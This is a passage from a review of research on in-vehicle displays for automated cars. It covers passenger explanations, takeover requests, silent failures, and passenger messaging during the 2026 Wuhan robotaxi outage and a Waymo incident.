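| Nothing further | 56.7 |
| Questions and answers | 58.3 |
| A written explanation | 65.1 |
| A written explanation, then questions and answers | 65.1 |

Both groups that received the written explanation scored significantly higher than both groups that didn't. Questions and answers alone were not significantly better than the video alone, and adding them to the written explanation did not raise the score significantly either.

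This is probably because people don't know what they have missed. In the group that had only questions and answers, 42% of the questions concerned the events in the video. The test also favoured the written explanation, because the researchers based both the explanation and the quiz on the same experts' notes. The explanation was long, and even mentioned that the airbag had not gone off and that the car had not rolled over. People had time to read it after the video, which a driver in traffic would not have.

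Asking questions might be more useful for learning about autonomous vehicles in general. On a quiz about this, the group with both the explanation and the answers had a median score of 68, against 64 in each of the other groups, but no difference between groups was significant after statistical correction. The model also answered these general questions badly. It was right about 95% of the time on events in the videos, for which it had the notes, but only 61% and 48% of the time on other questions in the two groups that could ask them. A current model would probably do better on general knowledge.

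A few incidents can strongly shape people's beliefs. After watching only crashes and near-crashes, the participants all got one quiz item wrong, answering that autonomous vehicles can't recognise a stopped vehicle in front of them.

### When should the car speak first?

If passengers often don't know what to ask, the car has to provide some information unprompted. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two rules for doing this with 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car in virtual reality. Under the first rule, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. Under the second, the voice spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had decided in advance which response to use in each of six situations.

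In the table, each pair of scores gives the average out of 7 with constant announcements, then with selective ones.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective rule | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
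| Emergency vehicle, phone task with pauses | At once | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, watching a video | Delayed | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, watching a video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Overall, selective announcements felt much less interrupting than having the car always speak (2.14 compared with 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 compared with 4.50), but less useful (3.71 compared with 4.51). Trust was nearly identical (4.96 and 4.95).

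Delaying messages worked best, making them less disruptive and more appropriate with no significant loss of usefulness. One passenger was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely." Delay only works for information that stays relevant. A passenger can still use news of a blocked drop-off point 20 seconds later, but not a warning about a sudden brake.

The case for silence is weaker. Passengers who were watching the road could see the pedestrian, yet they didn't rate silence as more appropriate than an announcement. Some saw no point in being told what they could already see, but others wanted evidence that the car had detected the pedestrian too, which they couldn't get by looking through the windscreen. Silence scored low on usefulness in all three situations, but this is partly because there was no message to rate.

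Passengers' pupils also widened more when the car gave no narration for the pedestrian or work zone. Hamid and colleagues interpret this as passengers still responding to events that were not narrated, but it could equally mean that passengers felt less at ease.

The message about the emergency vehicle was the same under both rules and came at the same time. Passengers still found it slightly more interrupting under the selective rule, perhaps because a voice stands out more on a quiet ride.

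Trust varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. Participants who trusted autonomous vehicles more beforehand found selective announcements more appropriate compared with constant ones (r = 0.79). A nervous passenger may want confirmation of things that a confident one would rather not hear about. The participants were all between 19 and 30, and 33 of the 41 had never experienced an automated vehicle, so preferences could differ among regular robotaxi users.

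### Why the results differ

More information raised scores in one of these experiments and changed nothing in another, largely because the tasks differed. A written explanation helps people answer factual questions, but it doesn't necessarily change whether they would grab the wheel when another car cuts in, because they can see that danger without a display. Trust in the car's announcements may also stay the same when messages are removed, if some passengers welcome the quiet and others miss the confirmation.

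The findings on risk are harder to reconcile. Passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study wanted to hear about important events immediately, but people in Ha and colleagues' 2020 study preferred no explanation when they perceived a high risk. The findings may differ because an important event, such as an approaching ambulance, isn't always frightening. Length may also matter, since some of Hamid and colleagues' participants said a brief acknowledgement would be enough. A direct test would compare a two-word message with a full sentence at several levels of danger.

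Experience probably matters too, but these studies can't show how. Hamid and colleagues found no significant effect of previous experience with automated vehicles, but only eight of their participants had any.

For a driver who may have to act, the safest choice is a fixed display with few items, each in a familiar place. The driver may not have time to ask a question, and a layout that keeps changing makes a quick glance less reliable. For a passenger, the display could show a short reason for any surprising manoeuvre by default, with more detail on request and a quieter setting for those who want it. A screen has an advantage over a voice because a written reason can appear at once and stay until the passenger looks up. A passenger absorbed in a film may not look up until the car has been standing still for some time.

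## How can a display tell a driver when to take over?

When a car detects that it has reached its limits and issues a takeover request, a display can get the driver's attention and explain the problem. In a silent failure, the car doesn't detect the problem and issues no request. The display can then only show what the software has detected and what it plans to do, and the driver has to spot the mistake.

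### A Level 3 takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads, and roadworks have closed the lane ahead. That speed is normal for a motorway, though faster than current Level 3 permissions generally allow. The car covers 36.1 metres a second, so if it detects the closure 361 metres away, the driver has ten seconds before the car reaches it.

1. The car detects that it can't handle the closed lane.
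2. It issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message, and may start to slow down.
3. The driver looks up, puts the book down and reaches for the wheel.
4. The driver works out what is wrong and what to do about it.
5. The driver makes a first deliberate movement, such as braking or steering towards the next lane.
6. The driver regains stable control, which here means being safely in the next lane at a suitable speed.

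The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car would reach its limit if it kept its speed. The takeover time runs from the request to step 5. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles using this definition. Researchers typically count a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down as the first deliberate movement.

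Two studies in the review found that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, but the time they need to understand the scene varies much more. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready, and a good display can help most at step 4.

### How long do drivers need?

Zhang and others' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies provides the broadest figures, shown here as distances alongside the time budgets in the review.

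| | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis | 0.69 s | 25 m |
| Mean of all the average takeover times | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| A time budget that experimenters often use | 7 s | 253 m |
| The budget in the roadworks example | 10 s | 361 m |
| Longest budget that researchers suggested | 15 s | 542 m |
| Slowest average takeover time | 19.79 s | 715 m |

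A typical driver would start to act about 98 metres after the request, with 263 metres left before the roadworks. But many drivers are much slower than the average. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency.

How long drivers take to resume control depends partly on how much time they have. In a 2024 study by Wu and others, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Traffic also affects takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and others, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one. A quick takeover may also be unsafe, since a driver who brakes before understanding the scene can endanger the cars behind.

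Liang and colleagues list 11 studies whose suggested time budgets for taking over range from 5 to 15 seconds. Nine of them compared several budgets, and six of those nine favoured the longest they tried, usually 7 or 8 seconds, so an even longer one might have done better. However, Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to a minute and still settled on 10 seconds. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because nothing seems wrong yet.

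Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the time budget to the driver by having the car predict the takeover time and add a buffer. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from most of the studies they list. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 312 metres in the combined time. It can plan that far ahead for roadworks on its map or the end of an approved stretch of motorway. For a crash just beyond a bend, the budget depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect it, however slow the driver is.

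Slowing down gives the driver more time to take over. If the car in the example brakes at a fairly gentle 1.8 metres per second squared from the moment of the request, it stops just before the roadworks after 20 seconds, instead of reaching them after 10. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the driver is still needed. The display should make clear that the car is braking on purpose, or the driver may waste time wondering why it is slowing.

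### What a picture adds to a sound

A driver who is looking at a phone can miss a message on the windscreen. A sound or a vibrating seat doesn't depend on where the driver is looking. The review gives these average takeover times from a 2019 experiment by Yoon and others:

| Signal | While on the phone | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration only | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
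| Sound only | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded most slowly to the visual signal alone. Adding it to a sound saved 0.21 to 0.26 seconds, or 8 to 9 metres at 130 km/h, and combining all three signals was no better than the best pairs. These differences are small compared with those between drivers, whose times typically differed from the average by about a second.

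The better argument for a picture is that it stays in view, as a written explanation for a passenger does. It can also show which lane is closed.

### On the windscreen or on a tablet?

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) tested where a takeover request should appear. In a simulator, 29 people typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet until they received a warning. It appeared either in their line of sight, like a head-up display, or on another tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. They then had seven seconds to press a button on the wheel before the car would hit an obstacle.

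People missed 3 takeover requests on the head-up display and 15 on the tablet. The published averages imply 116 requests on each, so the miss rates were about 3% and 13%. When people responded, they took 2.59 seconds with the head-up display and 2.78 seconds with the tablet. They also steered more smoothly after a request on the head-up display.

The missed requests matter much more than the 0.19 seconds. But Gomaa and colleagues describe no sound in this experiment, and a sound would presumably have alerted some of the people who missed the request on the tablet. The gap in missed requests would probably be smaller in a real car.

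The display's position mattered mainly for people who were absorbed in their task. Gomaa and colleagues used eye-tracking data to sort participants into two groups. The 14 who looked at the road longer missed 4 requests and responded equally fast to both displays. The 15 who looked at it less missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet. The two groups overlapped considerably, so the difference between them is a tendency rather than evidence of two distinct types of driver.

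A separate experiment with 37 people tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds for taking over. The takeover request used sound and a visual countdown, and there was no danger ahead. The time budget did not significantly affect how widely people looked around or a measure of mental effort based on brain activity, though people's own workload ratings differed between budgets. Some people waited until the countdown ran out. A countdown may encourage this by showing drivers how long they can put off looking at the road.

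Gomaa and colleagues did not combine the two experiments, so they can't show whether a head-up display makes up for giving drivers less time to take over. They recommend head-down displays for hazardous events in simple surroundings. This seems to conflict with their results, because the head-up display sped up responses in the low-complexity scenes, all of which involved hazards. On fast rural roads, it made no significant difference.

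### Does it help to give a reason?

The message "Take over" makes a driver look up but doesn't show where to look. "Lane closed, move left" identifies the problem and suggests what to do, which should shorten step 4 if the driver can understand it at a glance.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to steer around a crash on a motorway. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but how well they drove afterwards depended more on their spare capacity, which is their ability minus the demands of the task. Displaying a reason for the takeover may therefore speed up the response if it improves awareness, but may make the driving worse if it takes effort to read. The experiment didn't vary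 the message, so it can't show the net effect.

Advice also takes time to work. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied whether drivers make good use of a car's suggestions. They asked people how much they would gain or lose from each choice, then weighted the answers by the car's accuracy. For example, if following a warning to swerve is worth +8 when the warning is right and −2 when it is wrong, and the car is right 90% of the time, the expected value is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7.

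When people in a simulator had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, the value of their choices came close to the best possible. With less time, they tended to make the cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, regardless of the car's suggestion. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. If a takeover request leaves the driver less time than that, the driver will probably ignore any detailed advice, and a loud noise may work just as well.

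A direct test would compare the same request with and without a reason at several time budgets.

### When the car has missed the hazard

In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display can help drivers do this. In a moving simulator, 48 people supervised a Level 2 car in a city, each using one of four versions of an augmented-reality windscreen.

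| Version | In normal driving | In a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| No display | Nothing | Nothing |
| Detected objects | Coloured boxes around signs, pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles | No box around the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with shading for the stopping distance | A line that runs through the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | A missing box, a line through the hazard, or both |

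Each driver faced six failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as an advertising board in front of a pedestrian. Drivers had about ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision.

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events for which Wang and colleagues published totals. Their odds of doing so were about 9 times higher when the hazard was visible from the start and about 15 times higher by day than at night, though both estimates are imprecise.

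Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by improving drivers' situation awareness. They estimated how much each display raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness and how strongly those ratings were linked to success, then multiplied the two. The result was about 0.43 on the model's scale for the boxes (0.840 × 0.512), 0.33 for the path and 0.21 for both together, all statistically significant. None of the displays had a significant effect on success except through these ratings.

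The link between awareness and success is the weak point, because participants rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just failed to avoid a pedestrian will probably report having been less aware, so the outcome may have partly shaped the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers.

Each display's total effect is safer to interpret than its direct and indirect parts, because the researchers decided who got which display. Adding the direct and indirect estimates gives about 0.44 for the boxes, 0.19 for the boxes and path together, and −0.02 for the path alone. The direct estimates are so imprecise that probably none of these totals differs reliably from zero. The evidence that the displays prevent crashes is thin, but with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed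 a moderate benefit.

The effect on trust is more worrying, because showing the path raised trust in a car that had repeatedly been about to crash. On a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91, trust was 15.5 points higher with the path and 20.8 points higher with both the path and the boxes than with no display. The boxes alone improved awareness the most and did not significantly raise trust, which is arguably better for someone supervising an unreliable car. Adding the path to the boxes reduced awareness, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

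The researchers write in their discussion that awareness was higher when driving at night, but their statistics show that it was lower.

### When a planned path can reveal a mistake

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers during silent failures. The projected path can reveal a mistake several seconds before the car's movement does. If the path runs into a construction zone, the driver can brake before the car gets there.

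How much warning the line gives depends on how far ahead it reaches. A three-second line ends 42 metres ahead at 50 km/h and 108 metres ahead at 130 km/h. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, so they would have almost no time left even if they noticed the error as soon as the line touched the hazard. A five-second line would leave a little over two seconds.

A path that continues past a pedestrian is ambiguous unless the display also shows speed. Wang and colleagues address this by shading the stopping distance, but this gives the driver one more thing to interpret.

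Some mistakes don't appear in the line that shows the car's planned path. If a pedestrian is hidden behind an advertising board, a working car will draw the same straight line as a faulty one. If the plan is correct but the brakes or steering don't carry it out, the line will look fine until the car departs from it. The line is also useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows the path the car will actually follow.

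A missing box is harder to use than a bad path because the driver has to notice that something isn't there. A missing box reliably signaled failure in the experiment, but it doesn't on Tesla's screen, where a driver who braked for every missing object would brake far too often.

As in Kunze and colleagues' experiment, participants had reason to expect trouble, because they had practised with one silent failure and then faced six more, about one every five minutes.

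### What drivers do on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 people using driver assistance in everyday traffic. About two-thirds of the recordings involved car manufacturers' own systems, and the rest involved openpilot, a system from comma.ai. The study then examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

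When drivers braked or steered, they did so before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. In laboratory takeovers, by contrast, the car usually makes a request and the driver responds. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, partly because systems are often programmed to switch off when the driver brakes.

The danger of a collision often kept growing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, so a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives 4 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

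A driver may be braking hard enough even if the time to collision is still falling. In the same example, the driver can avoid a crash by slowing relative to the other car at 1.25 metres per second squared, but the time to collision rises at once only if they slow at more than 2.5. If they slow at 2, the time to collision falls at first, but they stop closing in with 15 metres to spare.

The results show that a takeover isn't complete when the driver touches the brake. Any display of the car in front should stay on for at least a few seconds after the system switches off, because the driver still needs it.

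Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that seemed especially dangerous. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the recorded data omitted a vehicle visible in the video, showed it late or didn't match the video. A display based on the same data would have had the same error, so an attentive driver might have noticed a vehicle missing from the screen. The researchers can't tell whether the car's own system made this mistake, because manufacturers don't reveal which vehicle their software is tracking.

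Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than a person would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to predict how quickly a human driver would have been closing in beforehand. They expressed this as the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 0.25 per second in the example. For every 0.01 by which the actual value exceeded the prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. The link is statistically clear, but including it only slightly improves takeover predictions based on speed and distance alone.

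This suggests a use for displays that none of these studies tested. If the screen showed that the car had detected the vehicle ahead and was about to brake, the driver could wait. If it showed no plan to brake, the driver could act sooner.

The recordings include only takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers failed to notice a problem. They also contain no video of the driver, so they can't show whether anyone was looking at a display.

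### Which functions are still on?

Drivers can also misjudge whether the car is driving itself. Researchers call this mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which functions are active. It can happen before a takeover, when a driver thinks the car is steering but it isn't, or just after one.

Wang and Zhou's descriptions of the controls show how easily a driver could misjudge which systems are on. Braking usually switches off speed control. Pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only override it, depending on the car. If a driver speeds up to pass a lorry and then lifts their foot, one car may resume speed control while another slows down. In a car with separate steering and speed control, switching off one may leave the other on.

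A display should show steering and speed control separately and distinguish "off" from "paused while you press the accelerator", which a single green icon can't do. When control passes between car and driver, it should change the symbol and play a sound, because the driver may be looking elsewhere. *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that displays of the driving mode, combined with acoustic warnings, led to faster and safer responses.

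### Watching the driver

The car can also monitor the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals detect whether hands and feet are in place, and a camera can follow the driver's eyes. If the driver hasn't looked at the road for a while, the car could then issue a takeover request earlier or more loudly. The eye-tracking results from Gomaa and colleagues support this approach, since the people who looked at the road less missed more than three times as many requests.

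In their review, Liang and colleagues call visual attention a strong predictor of slow responses but warn that poor light or an obstructed view of the eyes can interfere with measuring it by camera. They also describe the method inconsistently, as ready to use in one place and still emerging in another.

Drivers can also look at the road without understanding it. Wang and colleagues hoped that brain activity might be a better measure of understanding. They found that drivers who reported better awareness had weaker alpha waves, a brain rhythm that tends to fade with visual attention, but their model explained only about 5% of the variation. It also required a cap with 32 sensors, which few people would wear for everyday driving.

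### Can any display keep an idle supervisor alert?

A sceptic could argue that showing drivers possible errors is futile, because people are bad at watching for rare events and a display is one more thing to watch. On this view, a driver who has stopped checking the road will also stop checking the screen.

In earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly when lane keeping failed silently, and drivers braked later in silent failures than when driving manually.

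A recent experiment by Hager and colleagues is also discouraging. In a moving simulator, 50 people sat in a Level 3 car that followed only 10 metres behind another vehicle at 80 km/h. In half the trials, a screen constantly showed whether the two vehicles were connected and how far apart they were. An alarm sounded if the gap became too small. Then the vehicle in front braked and the connection broke, so the driver had to respond.

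Without the display, drivers intervened about 80% more often while everything was still working. Hager and colleagues count the lower rate with the display as a benefit, because unnecessary interventions disrupt the convoy. But the display had no significant effect on how fast drivers braked, and crashes were more common with it.

| Braking by the vehicle in front | Crashes with the display | Crashes without it |
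|---|---|---|
| Mild (2 m/s²) | 38.8% | 20.0% |
| Moderate (4 m/s²) | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Hard (6 m/s²) | 32.7% | 18.0% |

The difference in crashes wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.109), so it may be chance, but the display could plausibly have caused it. People could intervene whenever the gap felt too small, and those without the display may have been further back when the vehicle ahead braked. If so, their "unnecessary" interventions protected them, and the display removed that protection by making a 10-metre gap feel safe.

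The task was also nearly impossible. If the driver did nothing, the cars would collide in about 1.8 seconds when the vehicle in front braked hard, and in about 3.2 seconds when it braked mildly. Hager and colleagues report that they compared response times only in trials with a gap of at least two seconds, or 44 metres, which probably excludes the most urgent trials. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a reassuring status display can backfire than that no display can help.

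The heartbeat display that Kunze and colleagues tested got drivers to look at the road more in the 40 seconds before a takeover. Moving a takeover request into the driver's line of sight cut the number of missed requests from 15 to 3. Drivers could notice changes in both displays while doing something else, whereas they will notice that a box has failed to appear only if they are already looking.

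The objection therefore applies more strongly to displays that the driver has to keep checking than to signals that interrupt the driver. But those signals depend on the car detecting that something is wrong, which by definition it doesn't do in a silent failure. A measure of the car's uncertainty might catch some cases in between, such as fog or a vehicle that the sensors detect only intermittently, but it would not help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

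None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the objection properly, which would require drivers to supervise a reliable car for weeks before anything went wrong. Until someone runs such a test, manufacturers would be unwise to rely on a display as the main protection against silent failures. Wang and Zhou point to systems that add braking force when the driver brakes too weakly, and propose assessing whether the driver needs this help throughout the seconds after a takeover. Such systems still need sensors that detect the obstacle, but they can help a driver who has noticed it late.

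## What should passengers who cannot drive the car be told when a ride goes wrong?

When a robotaxi stops in the wrong place, the passenger can't take over but still has to decide whether to stay inside or get out, whether to wait or call for help, and whether to call the company or the police. A useful message helps the passenger make those choices.

An outage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026 affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries.

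### What passengers saw and heard

When one passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, the screen read, "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats what seems to be the same passenger's account from the Chinese outlet Red Star News. In that version, the screen also displayed instructions to stay in the car and fasten the seat belt.

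Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An agent answered in less than 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, said staff were on their way, offered a refund and told the passenger they could get out. The door opened, and the passenger left.

Other passengers had a much worse evening. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes two of them, Lu and Zhou. Wang (2026) adds details of Lu's ride in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. A woman travelling with two friends spoke to WIRED for *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways*, and TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* describes what her screen showed. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) quotes a rider's social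 media post about being stuck on an overpass.

| Passenger | What the car showed or said | What happened when they called | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, on the Third Ring Road | After about 30 minutes, a voice message blamed a "network issue" | The number on the screen kept hanging up; a hotline promised a specialist | Police arrived with an Apollo Go driver after about two hours |
| Zhou, on an elevated road | Repeated warnings of a problem and advice not to open the door | After a long time someone answered and promised a specialist | Passing police rescued her after at least an hour and a half |
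| Woman with two friends, at an intersection | An instruction to stay on board until a representative came online | She needed 30 minutes to reach an agent, who gave no cause or waiting time | They walked away after another hour |
| Rider on an overpass | Not reported | Every agent claimed to have sent a specialist | Apollo Go's order ended in cancellation after 10.30 p.m., with the rider still there |

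Another rider wrote that pressing the SOS button only brought up a notice that it was unavailable. Lu called the SOS system useless, but Wang reports that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the system responded, so the system may have started working late. Lu's app still showed the trip as active, and Apollo Go charged Zhou the full fare.

Passengers with bad experiences are more likely to post about them and to interest reporters, so these accounts can't show how long a typical passenger waited. They do show that the operator didn't keep its promises to passengers in several cars, and that passengers with similar problems were told different things.

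### What caused the outage?

The police said their preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction". They did not say which system had failed, and they were still investigating.

Later accounts are more specific but less certain. The agent and the voice message both blamed the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that so many cars stopping at once suggested a broken link between the cars and the company's servers, more than a fault in the driving software. His inference is reasonable, but he had not examined the cars. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a programmed stop. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

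A lost connection is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the investigation can confirm it. None of these accounts gives an attack as the cause, though a passenger might well have seen the same screen during one.

### The message, piece by piece

The screen showed a driving system malfunction as the cause. This is consistent with the police statement, but the passenger couldn't check it, and minutes later the agent called it a network fault. Both could be true if losing the network made the driving system stop. But they sound different to a passenger, because a broken driving system might do something unexpected, while a car that has lost its connection is presumably just waiting. The passenger mainly needed to know whether the car might start moving again, and the message didn't include that.

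The advice to stay in the car was sensible for anyone in a middle lane. It was less obviously right for someone who had just turned a corner on an ordinary street, and the agent soon reversed it. The screens seem to have shown much the same advice everywhere, without reasons or exceptions. Staying also carried some risk. Futurism's *Reality Brake Check* reports at least three crashes, including one in which a driver hit a stranded robotaxi after the vehicle ahead swerved around it.

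The five-minute estimate was wrong, and the passenger could not check it while waiting. It may have been a stock phrase written for a single breakdown, which would be wrong once a whole fleet stopped. If 20 crews had to reach 100 cars and each car took 15 minutes, the last passengers would wait 75 minutes even if the crews wasted no time. An app that shows a robotaxi approaching on a map before the ride could show a rescue vehicle in the same way.

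As quoted, the message also gave no way to reach a person and didn't mention the police, who got Lu and Zhou off the road. The passenger had to think of the SOS button, and in other cars the button or the phone number on the screen didn't work. When a reporter called, Apollo Go's customer service said it could look into the problem only with a vehicle number, which a frightened passenger may not know how to find.

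### A better message for a car in a middle lane

A car that has lost its connection still knows a few things without outside help, such as where it is, how long it has been standing there and whether traffic is passing. It doesn't know when staff will arrive. A message limited to what the car knows might read:

> **This car has stopped in a traffic lane. It will not move until staff reach it or contact it.**  
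> Stay in your seat with your belt on. Traffic is passing on both sides.  
> If you see smoke or fire, check for traffic, then get out.  
> If you are in danger, call the traffic police on 122 and say you are in car 0417 on the Third Ring Road, eastbound, middle lane.  
> We have lost contact with our support centre and cannot say when help will come. The car stopped at 20:47.

The software must ensure that the first sentence of the message stays true. If the car could restart by itself, passengers would need a warning about that instead. The advice to stay in the car depends on which lane it has stopped in. If the car is beside a pavement, the screen could show instructions to get out on that side and wait away from the road. Operators should agree these rules with the police in advance, since support agents and passengers are not well placed to work them out on an elevated road at night.

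The screen should show an arrival time only after a named member of staff has accepted the job. It should then show where that person is and update if they are late. If it still shows a five-minute wait after ten minutes have passed, the passenger has good reason to doubt everything else on it, including the advice to stay inside. In the experiment by Kaufman and others, wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in a car that was driving perfectly well, so a false arrival time for help would probably lower it at least as much.

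This draft is too long for a driver to read in traffic, but a passenger in a stationary car has time to read it. Nobody has tested it. A fair test would have to include frightened people, and a comfortable simulator may not frighten many participants.

### When the car is refusing to move

Passengers can feel trapped even when the car works as designed, as they did in a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, two months before the failure in Wuhan. Erin Griffith reported in the *New York Times* that a man attacked the car while Doug Fulop and two other people were inside. The attacker punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. Waymo's cars don't drive off while someone is standing close by, so the car stayed where it was.

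The passengers called emergency services and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while a person was nearby and that they would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

A screen could have explained this without a phone call, where Waymo already gives reasons for ordinary stops. It could have read, "Someone is next to the car. It will drive on when they step back. The doors are locked." Passengers would then have known that the car hadn't broken down and what would end the wait. If support had called the police, the screen could have said so. The message should be silent, because an attacker who heard it might learn how to keep the car there.

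Like the five-minute promise in Wuhan, Waymo's assurance about the locked doors was one the agent couldn't be sure of. Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

But better wording would not have settled Fulop's complaint, because Waymo had told him why the car wouldn't move and he objected to the rule itself. He said he would avoid Waymo at night unless the company changed its policy. Griffith points out that a taxi driver would have driven away. The case for the rule is that a car that drove off when people crowded around it could run someone over, perhaps after its software mistook a drunk or a protester for an attacker. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles. He felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked, though his ordeal ended after about five minutes.

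A company that keeps this rule should explain it before the ride, when people can still choose another way to travel. Explaining it during an attack can only help passengers understand the wait.

### Would a button help?

Some passengers would like at least a little control over the car. For his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, put 36 people in a virtual-reality car that drove itself. Everyone took three rides in the same order:

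1. a five-minute ride without explanations or controls
2. a five-minute ride with two buttons but no explanations
3. a ten-minute ride with the buttons and explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", which half the participants read and the other half heard

Passengers could press the Inform button to ask for more caution, which made the car slow down. The button could also start a stationary car moving at up to 15 km/h. The Intervene button overrode the car, making it stop if it was moving or carry on if it was stopping. The effect of either button wore off after seven seconds.

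Speech had no clear advantage over text. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 0.25 points higher with speech (p = 0.47), and people who heard the explanations pressed the buttons about one more time on average (p = 0.52). With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Avgousti's thesis goes further and concludes that even minimal optional controls like these buttons can foster trust. The 17 participants who spoke positively about the buttons scored 5.03 for trust, compared with 4.35 for the other 19, a just significant difference (p = 0.047). They also pressed the buttons less often, 6.2 times against 8.5, but that could be chance (p = 0.18).

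The comparison doesn't show that the buttons increased trust, because the study measured trust only after the third ride, when everyone had them. Participants who were already comfortable with automation also trusted the car more (r = 0.48) and pressed the buttons less (r = −0.35). Liking the buttons may simply have been another sign of a favourable attitude to automation.

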